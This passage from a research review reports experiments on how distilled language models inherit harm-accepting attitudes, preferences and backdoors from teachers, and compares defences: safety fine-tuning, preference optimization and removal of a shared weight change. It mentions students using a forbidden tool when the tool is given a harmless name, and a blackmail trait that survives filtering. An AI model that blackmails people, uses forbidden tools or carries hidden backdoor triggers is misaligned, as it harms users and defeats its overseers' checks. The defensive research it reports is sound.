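Tang and Yen tested whether later safety training could remove an inherited attitude to harm. They took students of the original and harm-accepting Qwen3-32B teachers and gave each one of three kinds of training, with 5,000 examples apiece. Supervised fine-tuning used answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. General preference optimization used pairs of answers to the same prompts and trained the student to favour the safer one. Targeted preference optimization used new scenarios that resembled the ManagerBench test, where the better answer protected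 people but accepted damage to cheap property. The table shows harm avoidance afterwards:

| Student and later training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general preferences | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted preferences | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 points |
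| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, general preferences | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, targeted preferences | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but only by making all the students much worse. They complied with 60–65% of HarmBench's harmful requests, up from 7–21%, and lost 13–27 points on new science questions. The learning rate was 20 times that of the preference training and may have caused some of the damage, so this result doesn't mean that supervised safety training always fails.

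General preference optimization raised harm avoidance, cut compliance with HarmBench requests to 7% or less and changed science accuracy by less than two points. But the difference between students of different teachers remained. The optimization also made Granite more cautious when only property was at risk. Granite carried on in 92.7% of those scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, and in 75.4% after the optimization.

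The tool-use test suggests that some of the improvement was superficial. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, preference training cut that Granite student's use of it from 74.7% to 26.4% of scenarios with any tool call. When the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, the rate fell only from 86.4% to 70.4%. Even the first drop is uncertain, because the student left more than half of the scenarios unfinished and the test counted these as safe.

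### Removing a trait without knowing it

Safety training changes behaviour that developers already know to test. Egan and colleagues' method, described earlier, finds the weight change that a teacher's datasets share, and can also subtract it from the student. The method divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies between datasets.

Suppose three datasets move the student by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a useful skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average movement is mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely toward the trait.

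In Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the right amount of this direction removed animal preferences with almost no loss on the training tasks. Subtracting too much brought the preferences back and sharply lowered performance. To find the right amount, the developer exaggerates the change until the trait becomes recognizable, then writes a test for that trait. The method always finds some direction, even when there is no unwanted trait, and it may miss a trait that some datasets transfer much more strongly than others. Egan and colleagues have not tested it on backdoors.

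These are the main results and known weaknesses of each intervention:

| Intervention | Evidence | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in a clean teacher's answers | Harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4% in Qwen2.5-7B when half the answers were clean | Needs a clean teacher, and clean examples can strengthen some backdoors |
| Give the student a different base | Preference for owls of at most 2.1%, against 6.8–29.3% with the same base | Traits in ordinary answers still transfer |
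| Delete suspicious answers | Removes visible examples | Gemini's date confusion and blackmail survived |
| Repeat fewer examples | Animal preference fell from 34% to 2% without a loss in mathematics | Measured mainly on animal preferences, with an uncertain cause |
| Reword the prompts | Animal preference fell from 34% to 22% without a loss in mathematics | Most of the preference remained |
| Inoculation prompting | Specific prompts suppressed animal preferences | Must name the trait |
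| Train on text without probabilities | Triggered refusals averaged 1.1%, against 57.5% with probabilities | Visible habits transfer, as can backdoors with enough data |
| Liminal training | Average rise in animal preference fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points on mathematics data | Gemma kept almost a third of the rise, and there is no result for misalignment |
| Penalize movement towards a known trait | Malicious answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4% in Qwen2.5-7B | Must know the trait |
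| Replace unusual teacher probabilities | Attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 15.0% | Assumes an uncommon trigger word and lowers general ability |
| Supervised safety fine-tuning | None in favour | Harm avoidance fell below 8% |
| Preference optimization | Harm avoidance rose in every student | Students of different teachers still differed |
| Remove the shared weight change | Removed animal preferences with little loss on the tasks | Needs several datasets from one teacher and is untested on backdoors |
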